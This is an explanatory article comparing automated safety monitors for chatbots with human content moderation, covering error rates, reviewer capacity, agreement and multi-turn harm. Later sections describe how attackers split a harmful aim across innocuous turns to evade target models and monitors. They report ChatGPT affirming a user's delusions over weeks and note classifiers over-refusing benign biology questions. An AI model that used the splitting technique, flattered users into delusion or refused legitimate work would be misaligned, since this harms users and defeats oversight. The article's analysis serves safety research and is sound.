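# Automated safety monitors for conversations with AI models, compared with human content moderation

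## How software and people monitor conversations with AI models

A safety monitor is a trained program that checks a conversation between a person and a language model for signs of harm and can trigger an action when it detects them. It runs separately from the target model, the language model that talks to the user. Companies that operate chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or computer attacks, threats of violence, and signs that a user may be suicidal. The simplest kind, the guardrail classifier, labels a message or a reply as safe or unsafe according to a written policy.

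The same companies employ people to read some conversations. At OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, automated systems scan for possible trouble and trained staff assess what the systems flag. OpenAI uses both because, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software can detect a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. Social media companies had already built a similar arrangement, known as content moderation, for posts and comments. A common view is that automated monitors should complement human oversight, not replace it. Whether that view is right depends partly on where in a conversation a check can happen and on the consequences of a wrong result.

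### Four checking points

Suppose a woman caring for her elderly father asks a chatbot which of his tablets are dangerous to take together, and uploads a photo of his prescription. Her question is harmless, but someone planning an overdose could type almost the same words.

Software can first check a conversation before the target model answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs classifiers on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, these classifiers cover everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and stored memory, so they would check the photographed prescription as well as the typed question. They look for a narrow set of subjects, such as offensive cybersecurity and, on Opus 5.5, work in virology or toxicology that could be used for either medicine or a weapon,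 so a question about tablets should pass.

At this point only the user's message exists. A check on the finished reply, before the user sees it, covers both the message and the reply. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, call this full detection. The user has to wait while the target model writes the whole reply and the monitor processes it. A company can avoid the wait by showing the reply at once and withdrawing it if it fails the check, but by then the user may have read it.

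Chatbots usually display a reply as the target model produces it, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Software can therefore check the conversation at a third point, while the reply is still unfinished. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes two ways for developers to do this. In synchronous mode, the software holds back each chunk of text until the scan finishes, which delays the answer a little. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately and scans in the background, so the user may see unsuitable text before the scan blocks the rest.

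A partial reply is harder to judge than a complete one. If the answer to the daughter begins by naming the most dangerous combination, the monitor must classify it without the next line, which tells her to ring the pharmacist. *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on monitors of this type, reports that the missing text makes them block sensitive but harmless replies and leaves them more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies with a harm label on every token. The monitor they trained on it nearly matched the accuracy of detection on full replies after processing, on average, the first 18% of a reply.

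A single classifier can also check both the user's message and the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which one classifier first assesses the message alone, then repeatedly assesses the message and reply together as the reply grows. This classifier replaced two separate ones, one for messages and one for replies, because some replies look harmless unless they are read alongside the question.

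The fourth point comes after the answer is delivered, when the company can check the stored conversation. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the company can use slower methods and examine many conversations together. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a technique that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries account by account. This can reveal conduct that breaks the rules only when interactions are taken together, such as an automated influence campaign. This analysis would matter for the daughter only if other conversations on her account changed the meaning of her question.

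If she asks a follow-up, the checks run again. A user message and the model's reply make up a turn, and the whole sequence of turns so far is the trajectory. Earlier turns can affect later ones. When one of Anthropic's classifiers cuts off a reply, a developer has to rephrase or delete the turn that triggered the classifier, or clear the history. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the refusals will continue otherwise. The target model can also decline a request in ordinary text, without any monitor taking part.

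### Content moderation on social media

Content moderation starts from a written policy. According to *What Is Content Moderation?* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), policy teams write the rules, operations teams staff and run the review process, and product and engineering teams build the tools for moderators and for automation.

The company learns that a post may break the rules when another user reports it or when software flags it, which means marking it as a possible policy violation or sign of danger. The company used to find most such posts through user reports. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), software could by then find violations in a wide range of areas before anyone reported them, often more accurately than users did. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now says that its software removes most violating content before anyone reports it,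 and that people review posts when the software is unsure about their sentiment, language or imagery.

Meta puts those cases in a queue, ranked by how much harm the post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The company says that under the older system, reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, and too much of that time on posts that were trivial or plainly allowed.

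A human reviewer then works through an assigned list of flagged posts one by one and decides what happens to each. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as a typical hard case, since it often depends on the relationship between the people involved. Slurs are another, because the same word can be an attack from one speaker and self-empowerment from another. Reviewers can pass a case up to subject specialists. Reviewers' decisions also become training data, so software gradually takes over the kinds of case they have settled often.

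The last step is the appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that handles disputes with platforms, explains that a user can contest a removal. In 2020, Facebook was setting up an Oversight Board for some of its most difficult decisions. This workflow does not guarantee that two reviewers would decide the same post the same way.

### What differs with a chatbot

OpenAI has copied most of the content moderation workflow, including usage policies, automated flags, trained reviewers and appeals. But conversations with an AI model are a different setting, which changes what each step can achieve.

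Unlike posts, conversations with a chatbot are private, so one of Meta's three ranking factors, how fast content spreads, does not apply to them. Reviewing them is also more intrusive, because people tell chatbots things they would never post. OpenAI cited the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT interactions when it explained why it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, in a statement quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. People also read conversations for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

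In a private one-to-one chat with an AI model, the user is usually the only witness. OpenAI accepts reports from users, and *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, the Italian edition of its moderation rules, lists them alongside automated detection. But somebody who wants help with a crime will not report the conversation, and somebody in a crisis may not think of it, so most detection has to be automated. Even parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, though OpenAI may notify them in rare cases when its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress.

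A chatbot company's own model writes half of each conversation, so the monitor checks the company's product as well as the customer. A social network can only decide what to do with a post after someone else has written it, but a chatbot company can change a reply before it is written, by training the model differently or by giving it new instructions partway through the conversation.

Monitoring a chatbot also leaves less time to act than moderating posts. A reviewer can remove a post an hour after it appears and still protect people who would have seen it later. A chatbot's reply is due in seconds, and removing it doesn't help a user who has already read it. People cannot read every message in that time, so human review nearly always comes after delivery, and it may come much later or never. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes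 a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can fail by missing a harmful conversation or by flagging a harmless one. The table shows a hypothetical monitor's results for 1,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 22 | 968 | 990 |
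| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful before any monitoring, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags or blocks, 22 of 990, or about 2.2%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 8 of 30, or about 27%. The monitor is wrong about very few harmless conversations, yet nearly three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. Overall accuracy would hide this problem, because the monitor still gets 976 of the 1,000 conversations right. A program that never flagged anything would get 990 right.

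Precision depends on the base rate, which recall and the false-positive rate do not contain:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The rarer harmful replies are, the more false alarms a human reviewer has to read for every real case. In tests by Li and colleagues, a version of LlamaGuard, Meta's guardrail classifier, caught 82.7% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless ones. Its precision was 96.6% on a dataset in which about 44% of the replies were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same two rates would give a precision of about 27%. Even that may be too high, because LlamaGuard was one of three programs whose majority vote supplied labels for the data.

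Most monitors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold score at which the monitor acts. Raising the threshold in the invented example might cut false alarms from 22 to 2 and catches from 8 to 5, which would raise precision to 71% and lower recall to 50%. Meta made this kind of change in January 2025. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence" before removing content. Li and colleagues' streaming monitor has a second setting, the number of harmful tokens it must count before it ends the reply. Raising this number also reduces false alarms but increases misses.

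Operators often choose the threshold by its effect on traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that an early version would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When they ran the final system on live traffic without letting it act, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. A flag rate is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing which conversations were harmful. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate can be at most slightly higher than the flag rate. The flag rate gives no information about recall, which depends on how many harmful exchanges the monitor missed.

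Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, by either the monitor or the target model. Some companies deliberately accept a lot of it. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, the company cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a remaining "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. The company gives no comparable figure for how often the new classifier misses harmful requests, saying only that it still generally flags harmful and dual-use research.

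### Stopping, steering and sending to a person

An intervention is any action a monitor takes other than letting the conversation continue unchanged. Some monitors can label harmful text without intervening. Microsoft, for example, lets developers choose whether a control on a model blocks such text or only labels it. Most interventions stop a reply, steer the target model or send the conversation to a person, and the consequences of a mistake differ in each case.

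Stopping a reply is the bluntest response to a flag. The monitor blocks the request before any answer appears, or ends the answer midway. To soften the effect, Anthropic re-runs many blocked requests on a less capable model and notifies the user. If the monitor is wrong, a user with a legitimate question gets a worse answer or none, which is a reason to set a high threshold for flagging. The threshold can be lower when a flag only triggers a closer check. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one, and the first classifier's flags alone did not block anything.

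When a monitor steers a conversation, the conversation continues but the model's next reply changes. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the target model receives along with the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A specially trained model writes these notes, and ChatGPT draws on them for a limited time so that it stays cautious in later chats. If a monitor steers by mistake, the daughter may get nothing worse than a needlessly guarded answer about her father's tablets.

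Sending a conversation to a person adds human judgement but causes delay, and a false alarm means that a stranger has read a private exchange unnecessarily. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open classifier that returns a policy category and a confidence score with each verdict. An application can, for example, automatically block a request for help with a cyberattack when the confidence score is high, and send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a queue for human review.

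At OpenAI, the reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or escalate the case for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It made more than 200 of these referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI published no breakdown of the figure, so it is unclear how many flagged conversations its staff read for each referral.

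## The argument for automated monitors and the record of human reviewers

OpenAI's system, in which software flags conversations and people decide what to do about them, rests on a line of reasoning with four premises:

1. Some conversations lead to serious harm that the target model does not prevent.
2. People cannot read enough of these conversations, soon enough, to stop the harm.
3. A monitor can act in time, with a tolerable number of errors.
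4. People correct errors that the monitor makes.

The conclusion is that a monitor and human reviewers together do better than either alone.

OpenAI accepts the first premise for its own product, acknowledging in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems at times "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". The third premise depends on how well particular monitors perform, and the fourth on what reviewers do with the flags they receive. Even if all four are true, the conclusion follows only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations can overturn false alarms, but they can't correct the monitor when it fails to flag a conversation it should have.

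In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) present TrajSafe, a monitor that follows the whole conversation and can give the target model instructions before it replies. They write in their ethics statement that such monitors "should complement, not replace, human oversight in content moderation", but none of their experiments tests this. They compared TrajSafe with an unmonitored target model and with other automated monitors, using a language model to play the user and a classifier to decide whether the replies were harmful. People checked the scenarios beforehand, but nobody reviewed a flagged conversation or overruled the monitor. A test would have to give the same conversations to the monitor alone, to reviewers alone and to both together, and count the mistakes in each case. The paper proposes future studies with human participants,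 who would act as users seeking harmful help rather than as reviewers.

### How many reviewers a chatbot would need

The second premise is easier to check, because it is partly arithmetic. In late June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent an average of 2,627 million messages a day, according to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Each message normally gets a reply, so this is about 2.6 billion turns. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Assume that a message and its reply together also come to 238 words, so that each turn takes one minute to read. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, which gives:

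reviewers needed = 2,627 million turns × 1 minute ÷ 480 minutes ≈ 5.5 million

These 5.5 million people would read all day, with no breaks and no time to make decisions. At $20 an hour, they would cost about $320 billion a year. The length of a turn is a guess, but if turns were half as long, the company would still need 2.7 million reviewers. Traffic has also grown. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to the Chinese news item *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (DoNews). If each user sent as many messages as before, the company would now need more than 9 million reviewers. The true number is probably higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

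Speed is as much of a problem as volume. A reviewer who had to approve each reply before delivery would add about a minute to every turn. A reviewer who joined at the tenth turn would first have to read the previous nine.

A company could instead have people read only the dangerous conversations, after delivery. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At June 2025 traffic, that is about 1.3 million messages a day, which roughly 2,700 people could read if each message took a minute. OpenAI could afford that many reviewers, but they would first have to find the messages, and someone reading at random would find only one in every 2,000 messages read.

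Reviewers therefore need software to choose what they read, and its false alarms then make up most of their workload. A program that judged messages with the error rates of the hypothetical monitor described earlier (80% recall and a 2.2% false-positive rate) would flag about 59 million messages a day. Fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct, and reading all the flagged messages would take around 123,000 people. Whether people can read enough therefore depends heavily on the third premise.

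The record of human reviewers also depends on how much a company is willing to spend. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets posted on Twitter, now X, on a single day in September 2022 and had native speakers label them. Five months after posting, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The researchers then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and people review them from the top down. Three reviewers check each tweet independently, at 100 tweets an hour.

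With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English, and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits.

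Their estimate assumes that review happens shortly after posting, and it ignores reviewers' mistakes by counting a hateful tweet as dealt with once it reaches them. Tweets are also short. At 100 an hour, a reviewer spends 36 seconds on each, whereas a chatbot conversation of 20 turns would take 20 minutes on the assumption above. Still, the study supports only a weaker form of the second premise. People cannot find rare harm in billions of messages without software, and they cannot approve replies in real time. How much they can review afterwards depends largely on staffing and on how well the software ranks messages.

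### How often reviewers agree

If people are to correct a monitor, it matters how reliable their own judgements are. In the Twitter study, three trained native speakers independently classified each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under the hateful conduct policy then in force. Tonneau and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

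kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators' overall kappa was 0.50, which the researchers call moderate. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish across the eight languages.

Raw percentages can greatly overstate agreement. When the annotators also marked which tweets were scams, they agreed on more than 97% of them, mostly because almost none were scams and everyone could see that. The kappa for scams averaged only 0.25 across the languages. If chance alone would produce 96% agreement, for example, an observed 97% is only a quarter of the way from 96% to 100%, which gives a kappa of 0.25.

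These annotators may have been more careful than a company's moderators. The researchers planted four test items in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed them had to redo the whole batch. But the annotators saw only the text of each tweet, while a moderator may also be able to see images or the rest of an exchange.

Experts also disagree with one another. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses in serious mental health situations, and reported that they reached the same conclusion 71–77% of the time. If they used the two labels, desirable and undesirable, about equally often, chance would produce 50% agreement, and the kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, close to that of the Twitter annotators. But the clinicians were judging whether the model had answered well, not whether the user was in danger. OpenAI's tests also concentrated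 on difficult conversations, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

Outside reviewers also disagree with the decisions of working moderation systems. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled posts from Bluesky, a social network that moderates with both people and software. They judged 83.7% of the moderated posts unsafe, so they would have left about one in six alone. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, and concluded that harmful content can escape a combined system. The study had no version of Bluesky moderated by people alone or by software alone, so it cannot show whether combining them helped.

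### People and models judging the same material

The most direct comparison comes from Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares professional reviewers with six language models on the same 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Each video came from one of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers must avoid. Both reviewers and models judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The models received no training for the task, only instructions and a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol.

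The table gives the results for all three categories together. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score, which is low if either is low.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
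| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Human review cost about 65 cents a video, and the cheapest models cost about 2 cents. Gemini-2.0-Flash, the model with the highest recall, caught slightly more of the risky videos than people did. But based on the reported figures, it wrongly flagged about 150 of the 677 safe videos, while the human reviewers wrongly flagged about 15.

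That difference would matter more on ordinary traffic than in this test, where more than half of the videos were risky. If only 1% of videos were risky and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of the model's flags would be correct, compared with about 30% of the reviewers'.

The comparison probably favours the human reviewers. A senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their decisions, and may have let a doubtful one stand. The models had to match labels that came from the same human review. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models avoided some of the reviewers' mistakes. All six correctly put a clip of Dexter, a fictional serial killer, in the death and injury category, but the human reviewer did not, and the senior colleague had to correct the label.

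Tonneau and colleagues tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on a rarer harm by giving it the tweets that their annotators had labelled, with instructions but no examples. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. Older, specialised classifiers had the same difficulty at every threshold, mainly because they confused merely offensive tweets with hateful ones. They also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that they scored highest. The researchers therefore recommend using programs like these to choose which tweets human reviewers read, and leaving the decisions to the reviewers.

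Most research of this kind, however, cannot show a model doing better than people, because it uses people's labels as the correct answers. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), for instance, tests model moderators on ten human-labelled datasets, finds weaknesses and argues for human oversight. In such a test, every disagreement counts as the model's error, including any in which the person was wrong. A fairer design would give the disputed items to a separate panel that did not know which labels came from the model and which from people.

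Cheaper but less precise models can be used alongside human reviewers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a method that predicts when a model moderator is likely to be wrong and weighs the cost of a wrong decision against the cost of human review. If the model has a 10% chance of misjudging a video, a human review at Zefr's price of 65 cents is worth paying for when a mistake would cost more than $6.50. Even a small chance of missing a suicide risk would justify a review, because the harm would be far worse than a $6.50 loss, but the same chance of mislabelling an alcohol advertisement might not.

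### Harm to the people who read

Besides accuracy and cost, another reason to limit human review is that reading or watching disturbing material for a living can harm people. Levi and colleagues refer to documented harm to moderators' well-being and cite a 2023 qualitative study by Ruth Spence and colleagues. Qualitative research can describe how moderators suffer, but it cannot establish what share of them do.

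Researchers take precautions even with small amounts of harmful material. Guo and colleagues collected only 878 scenarios, about half of them harmless, but they warned the people who checked harmful content in advance and rotated the work among them. Tonneau and colleagues told annotators what they might see and let them withdraw at any time. A moderator whose income depends on the job may find it harder to withdraw.

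A monitor reduces the number of people who have to review messages, but it can make the work worse for those who still do. Someone who read 480 random ChatGPT messages a day would, on OpenAI's estimate, see one with signs of suicidal thinking about every four days. If the same person read 480 flagged messages instead, and a quarter of the flags were correct, they would see 120 a day. Better precision saves reviewers' time but removes harmless messages that would have given them some relief.

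Automation also shifts some of the exposure to the people who label training data, because they have to read harmful examples. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) cites *Scroll. Click. Suffer*, a report by the labour rights organisation Equidem that covers the human cost of both content moderation and data labelling.

### What people contribute

Human reviewers' clearest advantage is their knowledge of local context. All six models in the Zefr study classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, apparently because of the word "addiction". Two of them made the same mistake with a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company. The models generally did worse on material that was not in English. Tonneau and colleagues also found that hate speech classifiers performed particularly badly in non-European languages.

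This matters for chatbots because, according to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. These were also the three languages in which the reported number of moderators prevented almost no exposure to hate in the Twitter simulation. Moderators who know a language help only if the company employs enough of them.

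A second advantage of human reviewers is in recognising new kinds of harm. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that language models judge by past uses of language, while moderation depends on what words mean now, in a particular community. For example, a group might start using an innocent word as a slur after the model's training has ended. A company can add the new meaning to the model's instructions the same day, without retraining it, but somebody must first notice the change, decide that it breaks the rules and write the instruction. People are not always quick to do this, and they can miss a slang term that a model trained on a wide range of text would recognise.

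Human reviewers can also be held accountable: they can be asked to explain to a manager or a court why they closed an account, and can lose their jobs for closing it carelessly. A monitor can produce an explanation but can't be penalized, so responsibility falls on whoever chose to use it. A reviewer's accountability protects users more when outsiders can examine the decision. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, which makes independent audits very difficult. Reviewers of these conversations may therefore be accountable only to the company.

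Monitors depend on people even when no reviewer is involved in a case. People write the policy that defines harm, and often provide the labels from which monitors learn. For the Twitter dataset, 36 annotators produced 1.6 million labels, so each read about 45,000 tweets. At 100 tweets an hour, that would take 450 hours, or more than 11 full working weeks. The annotators earned between $5 and $24 an hour, depending on their country, education and experience.

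Models now do part of this work. Guo and colleagues had a language model screen their scenarios and expand them into plans for whole conversations, then had people check the results. During training, a separate classifier scored how harmful each conversation was. This reduces how much people have to read, but the classifier's mistakes can pass unnoticed into the new monitor.

### Whether disagreement limits a monitor

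It may seem that a monitor trained on people's labels can never be more reliable than those people, since they often disagree. Tonneau and colleagues hold a version of this view. They expect better data and models to help, but argue that ambiguity at the boundary between hateful and other speech will still limit performance, since even human annotators agree only moderately there.

Part of this limit concerns measurement. If one person labels a test set and gets 20% of the labels wrong, a monitor that judges every item correctly will appear to be wrong 20% of the time.

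The monitor can also learn from the majority opinion of several reviewers instead of one person's. If reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. A monitor trained on majority labels could therefore become more accurate than any of the people who supplied them. Tonneau and colleagues used majority labels and recommend several independent reviews, with training and clear guidelines, to reduce human error. The first author, an expert, also checked every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful.

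Averaging works only when the mistakes are independent. If none of the three reviewers knows a dialect, they will tend to misread a message in the same way, and the majority will be wrong too. Expert labels help if the experts know the dialect, but experts also disagree with each other, as the clinicians' ratings of ChatGPT show.

Averaging also assumes that there is a correct answer. In the earlier example of the woman who asks which of her father's tablets are dangerous together, one reviewer may regard a full answer as ordinary safety information, and another may think it too risky to give to a stranger. If the policy doesn't settle the question, neither has made a mistake, and a majority vote of a hundred reviewers would show only which view is more popular. Such disagreement may be less common in the most serious cases. Tonneau and colleagues expect reviewers to make the fewest errors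 on extreme hate speech, where their annotators agreed most.

Developers can train a monitor to predict what share of reviewers would flag a message, rather than to give a single answer. Under a majority rule, messages with predictions of 95% and 55% would both count as harmful, but the 55% prediction indicates that reasonable people are divided about the message. The company still has to choose the share at which the monitor acts.

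## Harm that appears only over several turns

In the studies described so far, reviewers and models mostly judged one item at a time, such as a tweet or a video. That works less well for a conversation with a chatbot, because a series of messages can add up to something harmful even if each message would pass review on its own.

### Choosing what to judge

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot tutor that may explain, suggest and comment, but may not write an essay that a teacher will mark. A pupil asks for three arguments about lowering the voting age. She then asks what a good opening paragraph might look like, requests a sample paragraph on each argument, one at a time, and finally asks for a conclusion. Tutors get requests like these every day, but after six turns she has a complete essay.

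A monitor that read one message at a time would find nothing to stop. It would have more evidence if it judged each message together with the reply. If the tutor had answered all six requests with only advice and no finished text, the pupil would still have to write her own essay. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same point about dangerous subjects in *One Turn Too Late*. A series of questions can be safe if the target model gives only general guidance, but harmful if its answers supply the working details.

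Even so, six exchanges judged separately each look like tutoring. The monitor has to read them together to see that the paragraphs form one essay. If the pupil opened a new chat for each paragraph, the monitor would have to connect several conversations. OpenAI describes this problem in cases of suicide and violence, where a request may look ordinary until it is read with warning signs from an earlier chat.

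Judging more text at once requires the company to keep and process more private material, and a longer record contains more remarks that could look suspicious. A single verdict on a whole conversation also doesn't show when it became harmful. Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor trained on such verdicts may interrupt people who are only exploring a subject.

The pupil had an aim and split it across several turns. Other conversations become harmful without anyone planning it, and the evidence about them comes from different research.

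### A harmful aim split into small requests

Target models and monitors have become better at refusing openly harmful requests. According to Shen and colleagues, attackers have responded by spreading a harmful aim across questions that look innocent, and newer methods choose each question based on the previous answer.

Guo and colleagues, who developed the TrajSafe monitor, built a dataset called HarmAmp to study harm that appears only over several turns. They took harmful requests from two existing test sets, HarmBench and Hex-Phi, and harmless requests that sound sensitive from a third, OR-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then screened the requests. A harmful request qualified only if the target model's help would add something beyond a web search, if the result would be usable (such as working code or a finished document), and if the task naturally fell into at least three stages. Harmless requests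 had to meet only the last two conditions.

Claude rewrote many of the requests that failed, and the screening removed a quarter of the harmful ones. The final dataset has 432 harmful scenarios (242 of them rewrites) and 446 harmless ones (47 of them rewrites). Claude also expanded each scenario into a plan of about four steps, with a description of the user's skills and motives. In 63.7% of the plans, the target model mainly fills gaps in the user's knowledge. In 23.1% it turns information about a particular target into something the user can act on, and in 13.2% it multiplies or adapts an existing harmful scheme.

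The researchers tested 132 harmful scenarios that they had kept out of training. In one version, a single request stated the whole aim. In the other, the model Qwen3-14B played a user who followed the plan and adapted each message to the previous reply. The table shows how often the target model gave harmful help without a monitor, as measured by an automated classifier.

| Target model | Aim stated in one request | Aim spread over several turns |
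|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% |

Part of the increase could come from repetition, since a longer conversation gives the target model more chances to slip. If Llama had a 9.85% chance of giving harmful help at each of four steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0985)⁴ ≈ 34%

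The actual figure was 86%. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives about 3%, but the actual figure was 42%. Splitting up the aim therefore seems to help the attacker much more than extra tries alone would. Qwen3-4B was not simply permissive, because it also refused a harmless request in 21% of the harmless conversations. However, the score measures only whether the target model gave a harmful reply, not whether the user ended up with enough to do damage.

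The pattern did not depend entirely on the original test sets. When the researchers used tasks from another collection, AgentHarm, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write the plans, Llama gave harmful help in 73% of conversations and Qwen3-4B in 38%.

All three target models are small. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025. GPT-5-mini did best in both versions of the test, which might suggest that stronger models would resist even better.

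The evidence on larger and newer models is less complete. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026) reports that three models with downloadable weights nearly always answered safely on the first turn, but that the share of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. The study covered only two harmful aims. Shen and colleagues ran an automated attacker against leading commercial models and collected 8,000 conversations in which the attack succeeded, based on 400 aims in chemistry and cybersecurity. The method clearly still worked on commercial models in the spring of 2026, but its success rate can't be calculated from this collection because it leaves out failed attempts.

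Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved both results. Because these results compare models, they do not measure how much an attacker would gain by spreading the same aim over several turns, which HarmAmp measures for the smaller models.

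### When nobody intends harm

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks broke free of the delusion after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

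Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts with his permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. Brooks was asking questions about an idea that excited him, without trying to get round any safeguard, and ChatGPT kept telling him the idea was important.

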